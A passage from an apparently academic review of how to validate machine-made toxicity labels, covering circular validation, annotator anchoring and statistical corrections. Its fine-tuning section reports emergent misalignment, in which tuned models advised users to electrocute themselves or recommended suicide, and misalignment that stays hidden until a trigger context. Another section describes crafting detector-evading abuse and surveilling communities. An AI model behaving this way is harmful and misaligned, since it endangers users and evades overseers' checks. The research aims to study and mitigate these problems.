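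They found no such effect when the task was to rate whether a phrase was toxic, because identity made little difference to those ratings. This is mildly reassuring, but they used only three rating tasks, and the larger survey by Goyal and colleagues found that groups can agree on average and still differ a lot on individual comments.

Wang and colleagues blame the loss of variety within groups on cross-entropy, the standard training objective, because it rewards a model for predicting likely text. That can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 60% of a group accept a word and 40% object to it. If a model gives "accept" a probability of p, its expected loss is:

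−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

This loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.67, and rises to 0.98 at p = 0.9. The objective therefore rewards a model for reproducing the group's disagreement. The disagreement disappears when the labeller outputs only the most likely answer, which is "accept" every time. Researchers often choose this setting to get consistent labels, as Törnberg did wherever a model allowed it.

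According to Wang and colleagues, sampling more varied answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a model outputs "object" at random 40% of the time, its answers still may not reflect whether the objectors are older members, religious members or people who have had the word shouted at them.

Such differences are real. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 300 posts with slurs, 21 community members completed the labelling. They were recruited through organisations such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so they probably had more in common than most members of their communities, yet they barely agreed. In interviews, seven of them linked their views to their personal histories.

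By contrast, Dorn and colleagues' labellers agreed with a kappa of 0.80 on posts by insiders. They worked from a detailed definition of harm, while Chance and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no training. Some of the consensus in a dataset may therefore come from the instructions rather than the community.

A dataset can preserve disagreement by recording the share of labellers who objected to each post. But five labellers give only a rough estimate of a community's view. If 60% of the community would object to a post, a majority of five randomly chosen members will call it harmless about 32% of the time.

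### What tuning does to the model

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves outside the labelling task. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tuned six small open models on 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, with no toxic content intended. They then gave the models 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse. Five of the six became more toxic. The share of toxic outputs from Google's Gemma-2B rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, higher than the 5.0% from the version Google had not instruction-tuned.

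Some inherited bias is useful in a labeller that works by writing likely replies, because a realistic imitation of a forum has to include its rudeness. But nobody should use the same model as a general assistant.

A more worrying side effect is emergent misalignment, in which tuning on a narrow kind of bad material makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code, and it went on to advise users to electrocute themselves. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models, each tuned on 13 datasets. They measured how far each kind of bad behaviour moved from its original rate r towards the maximum:

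shift = (new rate − r) / (1 − r)

For abusive content, the average shift was 0.64 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B. If 10% of a model's answers were abusive before tuning, a shift of 0.31 would raise that to about 38%. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the tuning method reached only part of its unusual design. The two newest models were the least affected, but two models are too few to show that the problem is going away.

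Tuning on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect. This seems to conflict with the 2024 results, but the 2024 data were ordinary rather than deliberately well behaved like these answers. Different models and tests may also explain some of the difference.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the 2023 proposal. A model tuned on insecure code or false financial advice learns to serve its users badly, which is different from learning to continue a pamphlet that abuses Catholics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a somewhat closer case, in which an internal version of GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and did so more often after tuning on harmless human-written data. A model may therefore need to be checked after tuning, even if the corpus is polite.

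The same paper reports that a small number of correct examples can suppress emergent misalignment. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) instead excluded the most influential words and word pieces from the tuning signal, which cut misalignment 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model. Excluding the same amount at random had no effect. The targeted method would be awkward for a toxicity labeller, since the most influential words in a hostile corpus might be the insults it needs to learn.

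Preventing misalignment during pretraining looks less promising. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained to behave better still became misaligned after bad tuning, as the other models did. Domingues and colleagues also cite evidence that some remedies only hide the problem until a particular context triggers it. The safest approach is probably to keep the tuned model away from users and use it only to label text.

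### Crafting offence and watching a community

A model that predicts what will offend a group could help someone offend it. An abuser could generate 1,000 messages, discard those that a standard detector flags, and send the one with the worst predicted reaction. This takes less accuracy than labelling most posts correctly, because the abuser needs only one message that works. The method is meant to find insults that outsiders don't recognise, and these would be especially useful to an abuser because they would pass a general filter.

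The same model could also be used to monitor a community. A government could tune one on a religious minority's forum and use it to find members who break with the group's beliefs or voice complaints that the group normally keeps quiet. The group's own leaders could do the same. Even an inaccurate model would be dangerous, because the people it wrongly flagged might have no chance to defend themselves.

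These risks are inferred from how the method works, not from documented cases, and they hardly arise for a seventeenth-century corpus. For living groups, a dataset maker could publish the labels and keep the model private. That would stop casual misuse, but not a government or company that can collect the same public posts and fine-tune its own model.

### When biased labels train other systems

Berezin and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors can become "instruments of exclusion" when they encode a majority's norms. In a 2019 study, Sap and colleagues found that detectors trained on biased tweets reproduced the bias on new collections, where they were more than twice as likely to call tweets in African-American English offensive or abusive. Among tweets by users who had reported their own race, those by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be called offensive.

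The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a study in which a widely used toxicity service rated many drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. A platform that relied on such scores would silence some of the people it meant to protect, and datasets later collected from it would contain fewer of their posts.

Data filters can mistake harmless slang for toxic text before a model is trained. *SLAyiNG* (2025) is a collection of queer slang whose examples were all labelled harmless. The filter for Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text, scored 7.81% of them as toxic, and a hate-speech detector called HateBERT scored 31.16% as toxic. The Dolma filter was trained on comments released by Jigsaw. Examples with reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, so filtering would mainly remove the usage that models already misread.

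The effect on the next model depends on what else the filter removes. Suppose it drops 31% of the harmless posts that contain a certain slur and 80% of the abusive ones. The next model's training data will then contain the word mostly in harmless use, which might make the model too lenient. If the filter instead drops 80% of both, the balance stays the same, but the model has only a fifth as much text to learn the difference from. Either way, it becomes a worse base for labelling that community's speech. The error is also harder to correct than a moderator's mistake, because an author can appeal when a platform removes a post but will probably never learn that a filter dropped it from a training set.

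## When does validation become circular, and how much error can it hide?

Checking labels against other evidence can catch inherited bias only if that evidence doesn't depend on the model, signal or assumption that produced the labels. If it does, the validation is circular, and a high score is weak evidence that the labels are right.

### How the circle forms

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a guide to the pitfalls of using language models as evaluators, describes circularity as a feedback loop in which an evaluator's assumptions and a system's design reinforce each other. In toxicity labelling, this can happen in at least five ways.

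- The same model labels the posts and judges whether the labels are right.
- A detector learns from a model's labels, and its makers test it on more labels from that model.
- Researchers define a breach as whatever draws negative replies, use negative replies to find breaches, and then cite the same replies as confirmation.
- People check the labels, but they see the model's answer before they give their own.
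- The dataset's makers keep only the posts on which the model and people agree, and then test on those.

*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on automatic grading of reports, warns that a shared model or even a similar prompt can create this circularity by accident.

Medical researchers call one form of circular validation incorporation bias, in which the test being studied is part of the standard used to judge it. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates this with a hypothetical study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which finger fractures need surgery. The researchers check which patients had surgery, but the surgeons looked at the X-rays before deciding, so the X-rays will seem more accurate than they are. The paper finds the same flaw in three studies of how well police recognise drug use. In all three, a sobriety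 test was used both to diagnose impairment and as the standard for judging that diagnosis.

### A detector that seems 96% accurate

Suppose a collection has 1,000 posts, including 150 harmless posts in a dialect. A machine labeller wrongly marks 100 of those 150 as toxic and labels everything else correctly. Researchers then train a detector on these labels. The detector repeats 90 of the 100 errors and makes 30 new ones outside the dialect posts.

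The detector differs from the labels on only 40 posts (10 dialect posts and the 30 others), so it agrees with them 96% of the time. But it is wrong on 120 posts, so its true accuracy is 88%, and it flags 90 of the 150 harmless dialect posts (60%).

Reporting results separately for the dialect wouldn't reveal the problem if the same labels were used as the reference. On the 150 dialect posts, the detector matches the labels 93% of the time but is right only 40% of the time.

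The test would also give the first detector a higher score than a better one that makes the same 30 errors elsewhere but gets every dialect post right.

| Detector | Agreement with the labels | True accuracy | Harmless dialect posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the labeller's bias | 96% | 88% | 60% |
| Has no dialect bias | 87% | 97% | 0% |

A researcher who had only the labels would choose the biased detector by a wide margin.

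The test fails because it assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the labeller's. When there are only two possible labels, any post that both get wrong counts as agreement:

agreement = 1 − a − b + 2s

Here a is the share of posts the labeller gets wrong, b the share the detector gets wrong, and s the share both get wrong. In the example, agreement is 1 − 0.10 − 0.12 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.96, or 96%. If the errors were independent, s would be 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012, and agreement would be about 80%.

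A very high score can be a warning sign. If 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector would agree with them only 90% of the time. A detector that scores 96% must have reproduced some of the labeller's mistakes.

The formula also shows that the detector's true accuracy can be lower than its agreement with the labels by at most the labels' error rate. With 96% agreement and 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy can't be below 86%. This limit is somewhat useful for the whole collection but of very little use for the dialect posts, because two thirds of their labels are wrong.

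### The reference scores for r/BlackPeopleTwitter

In the r/BlackPeopleTwitter experiment, Qwen 3 judged both the real replies to each post, which gave the reference scores, and the replies that the tuned Llama wrote. A mistake by Qwen 3 could therefore count as a success for Llama.

Suppose members often answer a good joke with mock outrage, and Qwen 3 classifies the outrage as real. The joke then gets a high PONOS score. The tuned Llama has also learned to write mock outrage, and Qwen 3 misclassifies it in the same way, so the prediction counts as correct. Perspective correctly rates the joke as harmless, but its rating counts as an error.

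Qwen 3 made mistakes, since its F1 on the human-labelled replies was only 0.78. That figure also rests on little evidence, just four people's labels for the replies to 56 posts. The researchers used the same replies to choose Qwen 3 over five other models, and the best score in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck, so 0.78 is probably a little too high.

Berezin and colleagues call the annotators "subreddit-native", but recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. The annotators identified as Black Americans and used the internet often, but they may not have known this subreddit's jokes.

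The results for GPT-4o raise further doubts. Its F1 on the human-labelled replies fell from 0.85 in the March 2025 version of the paper to 0.74 in the May version. Berezin and colleagues don't explain the change. They may have used a different prompt, or the reference labels may have changed when they left out seven of the eleven annotators. The drop of 0.11 is nearly three times Qwen 3's lead over GPT-4o in May, so a small change in method might have led them to choose a different judge.

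This could distort the tuned Llama's lead over the commercial detectors (an F1 of 0.69 against 0.35 at best). *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, a medical paper, simulated comparisons of two tests against an imperfect reference. The estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were often roughly right, and were badly wrong only when one test's errors closely followed the reference's errors and the other test's did not. The comparison between Llama and Perspective is set up the same way, because only Llama's score passed through Qwen 3.

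But a shared judge can't explain the tuned Llama's whole lead. Qwen 3 also judged the untuned Llama's replies, and that version had an F1 of 0.27, worse than the commercial detectors. The tuned version would therefore probably keep much of its lead if humans judged the replies instead.

The tuned model's lead is good evidence that it can predict which posts will get replies that Qwen 3 labels negative, but not that those posts broke the community's norms or that the detectors should have flagged them. The annotators judged only the replies, not whether the posts were toxic. Even perfect agreement with them would not test the main assumption, that a post with mostly negative replies broke those norms.

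An easy improvement would be to have community members judge a few hundred posts directly, without seeing the replies. The existing 56 posts are too few. If a model classified 80% of them correctly, the margin of error on its accuracy would be about 10 percentage points either way.

### Judges that are related to the labeller

Having a different model do the checking helps less if the two models are related. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how far a judge favours models trained on its own output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against each other.

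The bias score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across its own teacher and the rival teacher. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the rival judges, the average is 50%, and the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. The researchers average this score over both students. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B students, mostly taught by GPT-4o and Gemini.

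| Relation between teacher and judge | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher is a fine-tuned descendant of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The result for descendants is the most relevant to the 2023 proposal, because a model tuned on a forum or on old books is a descendant of its base model. Using the base model to check the tuned model's labels might be almost as circular as using the tuned model itself. The bias was also larger on subjective questions than on mathematical ones, and judgments of toxicity are highly subjective.

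However, the bias scores were close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students. The experiment also used long written answers, and the judges seem to have responded partly to style. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits roughly halved the score for the GPT and Gemini pair, from 17.5% to 9.0%. A one-word label such as "toxic" has no style, but related models could still share mistaken ideas about which posts are toxic. Li and colleagues didn't test that, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to toxicity labels.

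Search engine research offers an example closer to labelling, since the judge decides whether a document is relevant. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes a search run that researchers built with the help of a language model assessor. The run scored consistently higher under fully automatic grading than under human grading.

### People who see the machine's answer first

Human checkers can keep validation from becoming circular, but only if they judge independently of the model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community health, and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, while a control group saw none.

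In the control group, a majority of workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. In the groups that saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, whether or not the workers knew they came from AI. When GPT-4's choices were already highlighted on the screen, the five workers unanimously accepted 38% of them, compared with 8% in the control group.

This made GPT-4 look much better. Its F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both cases. Llama 3.1's F1 rose even more, from 0.44 to 0.79, when it was scored against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

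The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the labels. The control group found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts, while workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19. The workers who got help were no faster, but they were more confident that they had understood the task.

Some of the added labels may have been right. People who have to keep 20 themes in mind will miss some, and a suggestion could remind them. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent way to tell whether a suggestion had reminded people of a theme or misled them. Either way, labels from people who have seen GPT-4's answers are useless as a reference for judging GPT-4.

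Radiologists have a similar problem, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls diagnostic review bias. A doctor who knows that the first test was positive may search the second scan more carefully for signs of disease. The remedy is to withhold the first result from whoever reads the second scan.

One hate-speech study found little sign of anchoring. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators saw a model's hints while labelling posts that combine text and images, then later labelled 500 new posts without hints. Their agreement with each other was almost the same in both rounds (kappa 0.59 with hints, 0.57 without). If the hints had influenced them as strongly as in the New York experiment, agreement should have been much higher with hints than without.

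That is reassuring, but agreement between annotators is an indirect measure. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) points out that it can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestions, and that people's errors tend to be more systematic when they correct machine labels than when they label alone. The annotators in the hate-speech study also worked with the hints before working without them, so they may already have picked up some of the model's labeling patterns. Comparing how often their labels matched the model's with and without hints would have been more informative.

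Schroeder and colleagues studied crowdworkers and themes, not toxicity, and they suggest that experts may be harder to sway. But anyone judging what was offensive in 1590 is likely to be unsure, and so has more reason to accept a suggestion. The historian who reviewed a model's lists of hateful nouns from that period confirmed nearly all of them, which could mean that the lists were accurate or that the historian was too ready to agree.

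The New York experiment also gives a reason to be careful when two models from different companies agree. Llama's F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but 0.44 against the control group's labels. The models may have made the same mistakes, or the control group's labels may have been noisier. Either way, a researcher who used GPT-4 to check Llama would have overestimated how well Llama matched people.

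### Keeping only the cases where everyone agrees

Discarding disputed posts removes wrong labels, but it can also remove the posts that would have exposed a detector's bias. In the example of the 1,000 posts, suppose that people review all the labels and drop every post on which they disagree with the machine. The 100 mislabelled dialect posts disappear, and the remaining 900 labels are all correct. The biased detector now scores 97% (870 of 900), even though it doesn't flag any of the 50 dialect posts that are left.

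Easy cases can inflate a score even without any filtering. *DoGMaTiQ* cites a comparison of human and automatic rankings of 75 search systems. The correlation was 0.89 for all the systems but only 0.51 for the top 20, because most of the agreement came from recognising the bad ones. Most forum posts are obviously harmless, so high overall agreement on toxicity can also hide a lot of disagreement about the hard cases.

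The Microsoft study of images of disabled people, by Xu and colleagues, used an agreement filter more safely. To get training examples with written explanations, the researchers had GPT-4o judge each image and explain its decision. They kept an explanation only if GPT-4o's judgement matched the experts'. For harmful images, GPT-4o also had to find every harm the experts had marked.

The filter applied only to the training examples. The test images kept the experts' labels whether or not GPT-4o's answers matched them, so the filter couldn't make the test easier. But the smaller models learned only from images on which GPT-4o matched the experts, which could be part of the reason they did poorly.

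A weaker check in the same study used GPT-4o to grade whether each model's explanations were consistent with its decisions. GPT-4o rated its own explanations 100% consistent on the blindness images. Xu and colleagues found GPT-4o at least 97.8% accurate as a grader, but they tested it on the filtered training examples, whose explanations GPT-4o had written. It could be less accurate on explanations from other models or on harder images.

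*TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relied much more heavily on machine labels. Its dataset has 53,622 comments from the forums of a French video game site. GPT-4o-mini scored them all, and about 90% went into the dataset as non-toxic based only on its scores. A native French speaker labelled the other 10%. This split is sensible because the model tended to label too many comments as toxic, so its non-toxic labels were more trustworthy than its toxic ones.

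The researchers checked the rule on 500 comments and found that it matched human judgement 100% of the time, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. Toxic comments are rare, so even a small error rate matters. If 2% of the roughly 48,000 automatic labels were wrong, about 960 toxic comments would be labelled harmless, compared with the roughly 2,800 that the dataset contains. That would be about a quarter of all the toxic comments.

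The result also depends on the annotator. A second annotator reviewed the 250 comments in the sample that the first had called non-toxic, and called 3% of them toxic and another 13% "maybe" toxic.

GPT-4o-mini then came first in the benchmark built from this dataset, with 87% accuracy compared with 84% for the larger GPT-4o. Delaval and colleagues argue that this is not circular because all the models agreed almost perfectly with people on the comments GPT-4o-mini had labelled, so the differences between models must come from the comments a person labelled.

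That defence is hard to reconcile with their results. GPT-4o flagged 30% of the benchmark's non-toxic comments. If the researchers picked those comments at random from the dataset, GPT-4o-mini had supplied about 95% of their labels, so GPT-4o must have disagreed with many of them. The defence could still be right if the benchmark contains mostly hard comments that a person labelled, but the paper doesn't give the proportion. The two models are only about 40 comments apart, so a modest number of doubtful labels could explain the gap.

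The dataset has what medical researchers call differential verification, where some patients get one reference test and the rest get another. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, the bias this causes can go in either direction. Delaval and colleagues could find out which direction it goes here by having someone who hasn't seen the machine labels judge the whole benchmark, which is only 1,388 comments.

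### How much dependence is acceptable?

Complete independence is probably impossible, because most language models learned from much of the same internet and human annotators share assumptions too. One could reasonably reply to the criticisms above that some dependence is tolerable if researchers measure it.

There is some support for this. Li and colleagues tested ways to correct GPT-4 when it judged answers from its own student models. Without correction, GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student more often than it wrongly preferred the other model, a gap of 17.8 points. Adjusting its judgements using a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but changing the prompt to discourage bias didn't help (18.3 points).

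It is easy to test whether models favour their own work. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), a study of classification schemes for software engineering, compared each model's ratings with the average of the other models' ratings and found no significant sign of favouritism. But this kind of test can't detect an error that all the models share. If every model treats a dialect as rude, the comparison won't reveal it, and nearly all of the 19 models in Törnberg's experiment had that bias.

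It is safer to keep machine labels out of the test. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on almost 89,000 prompts. People had labeled each prompt with only one type of toxicity, and a program guessed the others. Ten people marked every type that applied in the 15,063 examples used for validation and testing. Because the detector was tested against human labels, errors in the guessed labels could make it worse but couldn't inflate its score.

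*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes a cheaper way to label discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A language model labels each discussion, a second program estimates whether the label is wrong, and people decide the cases it flags. To avoid circularity, the researchers built and tested the second program on discussions that people had labelled for earlier projects. This is a good use of old datasets, but any wrong label the program misses stays in the new dataset.

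Whatever the design, the labels' own error rate limits how much error validation can hide, and researchers can estimate that rate by having people label a random sample. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a detector's true accuracy can be at most 2 points below its agreement with the labels. Most researchers would accept that gap, and statistical methods can correct for some of it. But if all the errors fall on a group that wrote 15% of the posts, about 13% of that group's labels are wrong. The sample therefore has to be large enough to estimate the error rate for each group that the labeller might treat unfairly.

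The people who label the sample also have to work without seeing the model's labels. For old texts, historians should label their share before they receive the model's output, because a period may have only a few specialists and they can't forget a suggestion once they have read it. Court records of insults are independent of the model's labels, unless the model was pretrained on the same records.

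## How should machine-made toxicity labels be validated?

Machine labels should be validated by comparing them with the judgments of people who have labeled some of the same posts without seeing the machine's labels. Whether the labels are good enough depends on what they are for. They can give a usable estimate of how much of a forum is toxic even if a third of the posts they mark as toxic are harmless.

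### A procedure

A dataset maker could work in this order:

1. Write down whose judgement the labels are meant to estimate.
2. Draw a random sample of posts from the whole collection.
3. Have at least three members of the community label each sampled post without seeing the machine's labels.
4. Compare the two sets of labels, both overall and for each group that the machine might treat unfairly.
5. Change the context of some posts and check whether the machine's labels change when they should.
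6. Repeat the exercise as the community's norms move.

"Toxic" is too vague for the first step. A better description would be "the share of people posting here at least monthly in 2026 who would say this post breaks the forum's standards, after reading it and the post it answers". This specifies the audience, as Berezin and colleagues ask, and also determines who should do the labelling. For a seventeenth-century corpus, historians would have to estimate what a stated group of readers thought.

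The sample has to be random because people who check only the flagged posts will find the false alarms but none of the abuse that the model missed. But toxic posts are rare, so a random sample contains few of them. If 5% of posts are toxic, a random sample of 400 contains about 20. If the model catches 15 of those, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

Small groups raise the same problem. A dialect that appears in 15% of posts accounts for about 60 of the 400, and an error rate of 20% measured on 60 posts has a margin of 10 percentage points either way. With 200 dialect posts, the margin falls to 5.5 points. Sampling rare kinds of posts more heavily therefore makes sense, as long as the dataset maker records the sampling rates and corrects for them in the overall figures.

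Repeating the exercise with only new posts can mislead. If members call 22% of posts toxic one year and 28% the next, either the posts got worse or the members got stricter. The dataset maker can tell which by mixing some of last year's posts in with the new ones. If this year's labellers also mark 28% of the old posts as toxic, the standard has changed. Historians' understanding of the norms of 1650 also changes, even though the norms themselves are fixed.

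### Do the labels measure toxicity?

Labels can agree well with people's judgements and still measure something other than toxicity. If most of a forum's toxic posts contain swearing, a model that only detects swearing will match the members' labels most of the time. Researchers use the term construct validity for whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. To test it, they look for cases where toxicity or a likely substitute is present without the other, such as friendly posts that contain swearing.

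In their 2026 framework, Berezin and colleagues propose five such tests, which they call evaluation slices. The examples in the table are invented.

| Slice | Example | The labels fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Same act, different context | An old friend, then a new manager, makes the same joke about someone's weight | Both jokes get the same label |
| Different form, same harm | Someone posts an open insult, then the same insult in the forum's code words | Only the open insult counts as toxic |
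| Missing context | A post contains a slur, first with information about its author and then without | The label is just as confident without the information |
| Use of stress evidence | Members object to how someone spoke, then visitors from a rival forum pile on | Both kinds of reply have the same effect |
| Measurement and policy | The site raises the penalty for insults from a warning to a ban | The label changes |

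Berezin and colleagues set no pass marks. In the first slice, one version of each joke is harmless and the other toxic, so a labeller that ignores context gets one of each pair right. It would score 50% on individual texts but 0% on pairs, so it is better to score by pair. In the second slice, a labeller that calls everything toxic would pass, so the test also needs harmless remarks in two forms.

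Any label set that offers only "toxic" and "not toxic" can't express doubt, so it fails the third slice. Labels based on the basic PONOS score would do badly on the fourth, because that score counts every negative reply equally.

The fifth slice is a clean test only if the platform's rule stays the same. Berezin and colleagues also let researchers use a platform's rules as the standard for a norm violation. If the site changes a rule and not just a penalty, members may come to see the same insult differently, and the label should then change too.

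Community members have to supply the right answers here as well. No one should see both versions of a pair, because anyone who does will guess the purpose of the test. For old texts, a historian who has opinions of a remark from several people of the period could hold one back and score it as if a model had produced it. Underwood and colleagues do this with period answers to learn how much variation to accept.

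### Could the model replace a human labeller?

F1 scores and kappas have no natural pass mark. An F1 of 0.75 might be poor on easy posts but excellent on posts that divide the community. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) therefore compare the model with individual human labellers. Their test needs at least three labellers and usually 50 to 100 posts.

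1. Leave out one labeller, say Carol.
2. For each post, count how many of the remaining labellers agree with the model and how many agree with Carol.
3. Work out the share of posts on which the model does at least as well as Carol, and the share on which Carol does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than Carol's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of machine labels.
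5. Do the same for every other labeller, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that, out of 100 posts, the model's label is closer than Carol's to the other annotators' labels on 20, Carol's is closer on 15, and the two tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 85% and Carol's is 80%. The model clearly wins with an allowance of 0.1 but not with an allowance of zero, because chance alone would produce a lead this large about 20% of the time.

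Whether a model passes depends heavily on the allowance. Across the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tested, nearly every model passed with an allowance above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05. They recommend 0.1 when the human labellers are crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. An allowance of 0.2 seems too generous for a model that would replace historians, since they are the people most likely to notice an anachronism.

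The test also treats agreement with the other labellers as a sign of being right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic", a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the highest possible score. They acknowledge that in hate speech it is often a single labeller from an underrepresented group who spots the offence, and they suggest a version of the test that gives minority answers more weight. Another weakness is that careless human labellers make the model look good by comparison, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report how well the human labellers agreed with each other.

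The original test suits a fixed panel that labels every post, but crowdworkers usually label only a few posts each. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) instead repeatedly draw three human labels for each post, replace one with the model's label, and measure how far agreement falls. This requires neither a fixed panel nor a set of correct answers. By default, the model passes if they can be 95% confident that it increases disagreement by less than a tenth. For example, if people's agreement is 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, their disagreement is 0.60. A tenth of that is 0.06, so agreement must stay above 0.34.

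Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each model was given the prompt that suited it best. One image dataset has known correct answers, which allowed a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

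The results on harmful language are less encouraging. No model passed on Measuring-Hate-Speech. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. Only Google's Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three, including the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx raters. With 13 groups, a single failure could be due to noise, but a pooled test would not have shown the failure at all.

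The test means little if people barely agree, because even a model that answers at random can pass when their agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using it only when agreement is at least 0.2. In Chance and Chang's study of reclaimed slurs, community members reached that level for only one of the three slurs. The test also can't detect errors that the model shares with the people it would replace.

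### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

Often a researcher doesn't need every label to be right, only a good estimate of how much of a corpus is toxic. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to get one from many machine labels and a few human ones. The machine labels give a first estimate, and the human sample shows how far off it is:

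corrected share = machine's share in all posts − (machine's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

Here n is the number of posts that people labelled, and N is the number that only the machine labelled, which is nearly the whole collection. V₁ is the variance of the difference between the machine's label and the human label, and V₂ is the variance of the machine's labels.

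Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 posts as toxic. In a random sample of 400 from the 10,000, it also marks 30%, but people mark 22%. The model alone marks 44 of the 400 posts as toxic and people alone mark 12, so the two disagree on 56.

- The corrected share is 30% − (30% − 22%) = 22%.
- V₁ is 56/400 − 0.08² = 0.134.
- V₂ is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
- The margin is 1.96 × √(0.134/400 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.037, or 3.7 points.

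| Labels used | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machine labels | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| 400 human labels | 22% | ±4.1 points |
| Both, with the correction | 22% | ±3.7 points |

The machine's estimate has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is the only one that is clearly wrong. Its margin accounts for chance variation but not bias.

The correction is only slightly more precise than the human labels alone. Getting a margin of 3.7 points from human labels would take about 480 of them, so the 10,000 machine labels add roughly as much precision as 80 more human labels. The gain is small because the margin depends mainly on V₁, and the machine and human labels differ on 14% of posts, which is a lot when only 22% are toxic. V₁ is 0.134, not far below the variance of the human labels, 0.172. If the labels differed on only 4% of posts, half in each direction, the margin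 would be 2.1 points.

With a worse model, the corrected margin can even be wider than the margin from human labels alone. With the same 8-point gap, this would happen once the machine and human labels differed on more than about 17% of posts. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a method that adapts to the quality of the machine labels. The version in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies each machine label by a weight, λ, and the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. In the example, the best weight is about 0.57, which cuts the margin to 3.1 points. The machine labels are then worth about 280 human ones, so weighting is well worth the small extra effort.

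The method assumes that the sampled posts come from the same collection as the rest, and that the model didn't learn from the human labels in the sample. A researcher who picks a prompt because it did best on those 400 posts breaks the second condition and will probably underestimate the model's errors.

Correcting the total number of toxic posts doesn't fix any individual label. If the sample is typical, the 10,000 posts include about 1,100 false alarms and 300 toxic posts that the model missed. The correction lowers the total by 800 but doesn't show which posts are mislabeled. About 37% of the model's "toxic" labels are still wrong (44 of 120 in the sample), and a detector trained on them would learn from those errors.

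### Comparing groups and periods

Researchers may also want to explain toxicity, for instance by testing whether newcomers to a forum write more toxic posts than regulars. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method for this design-based supervised learning. It replaces each post's label with a corrected value:

Ỹ = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

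Here g is the predicted label and Y is the human label. R is 1 if people labelled the post and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the researcher would choose the post for human labelling.

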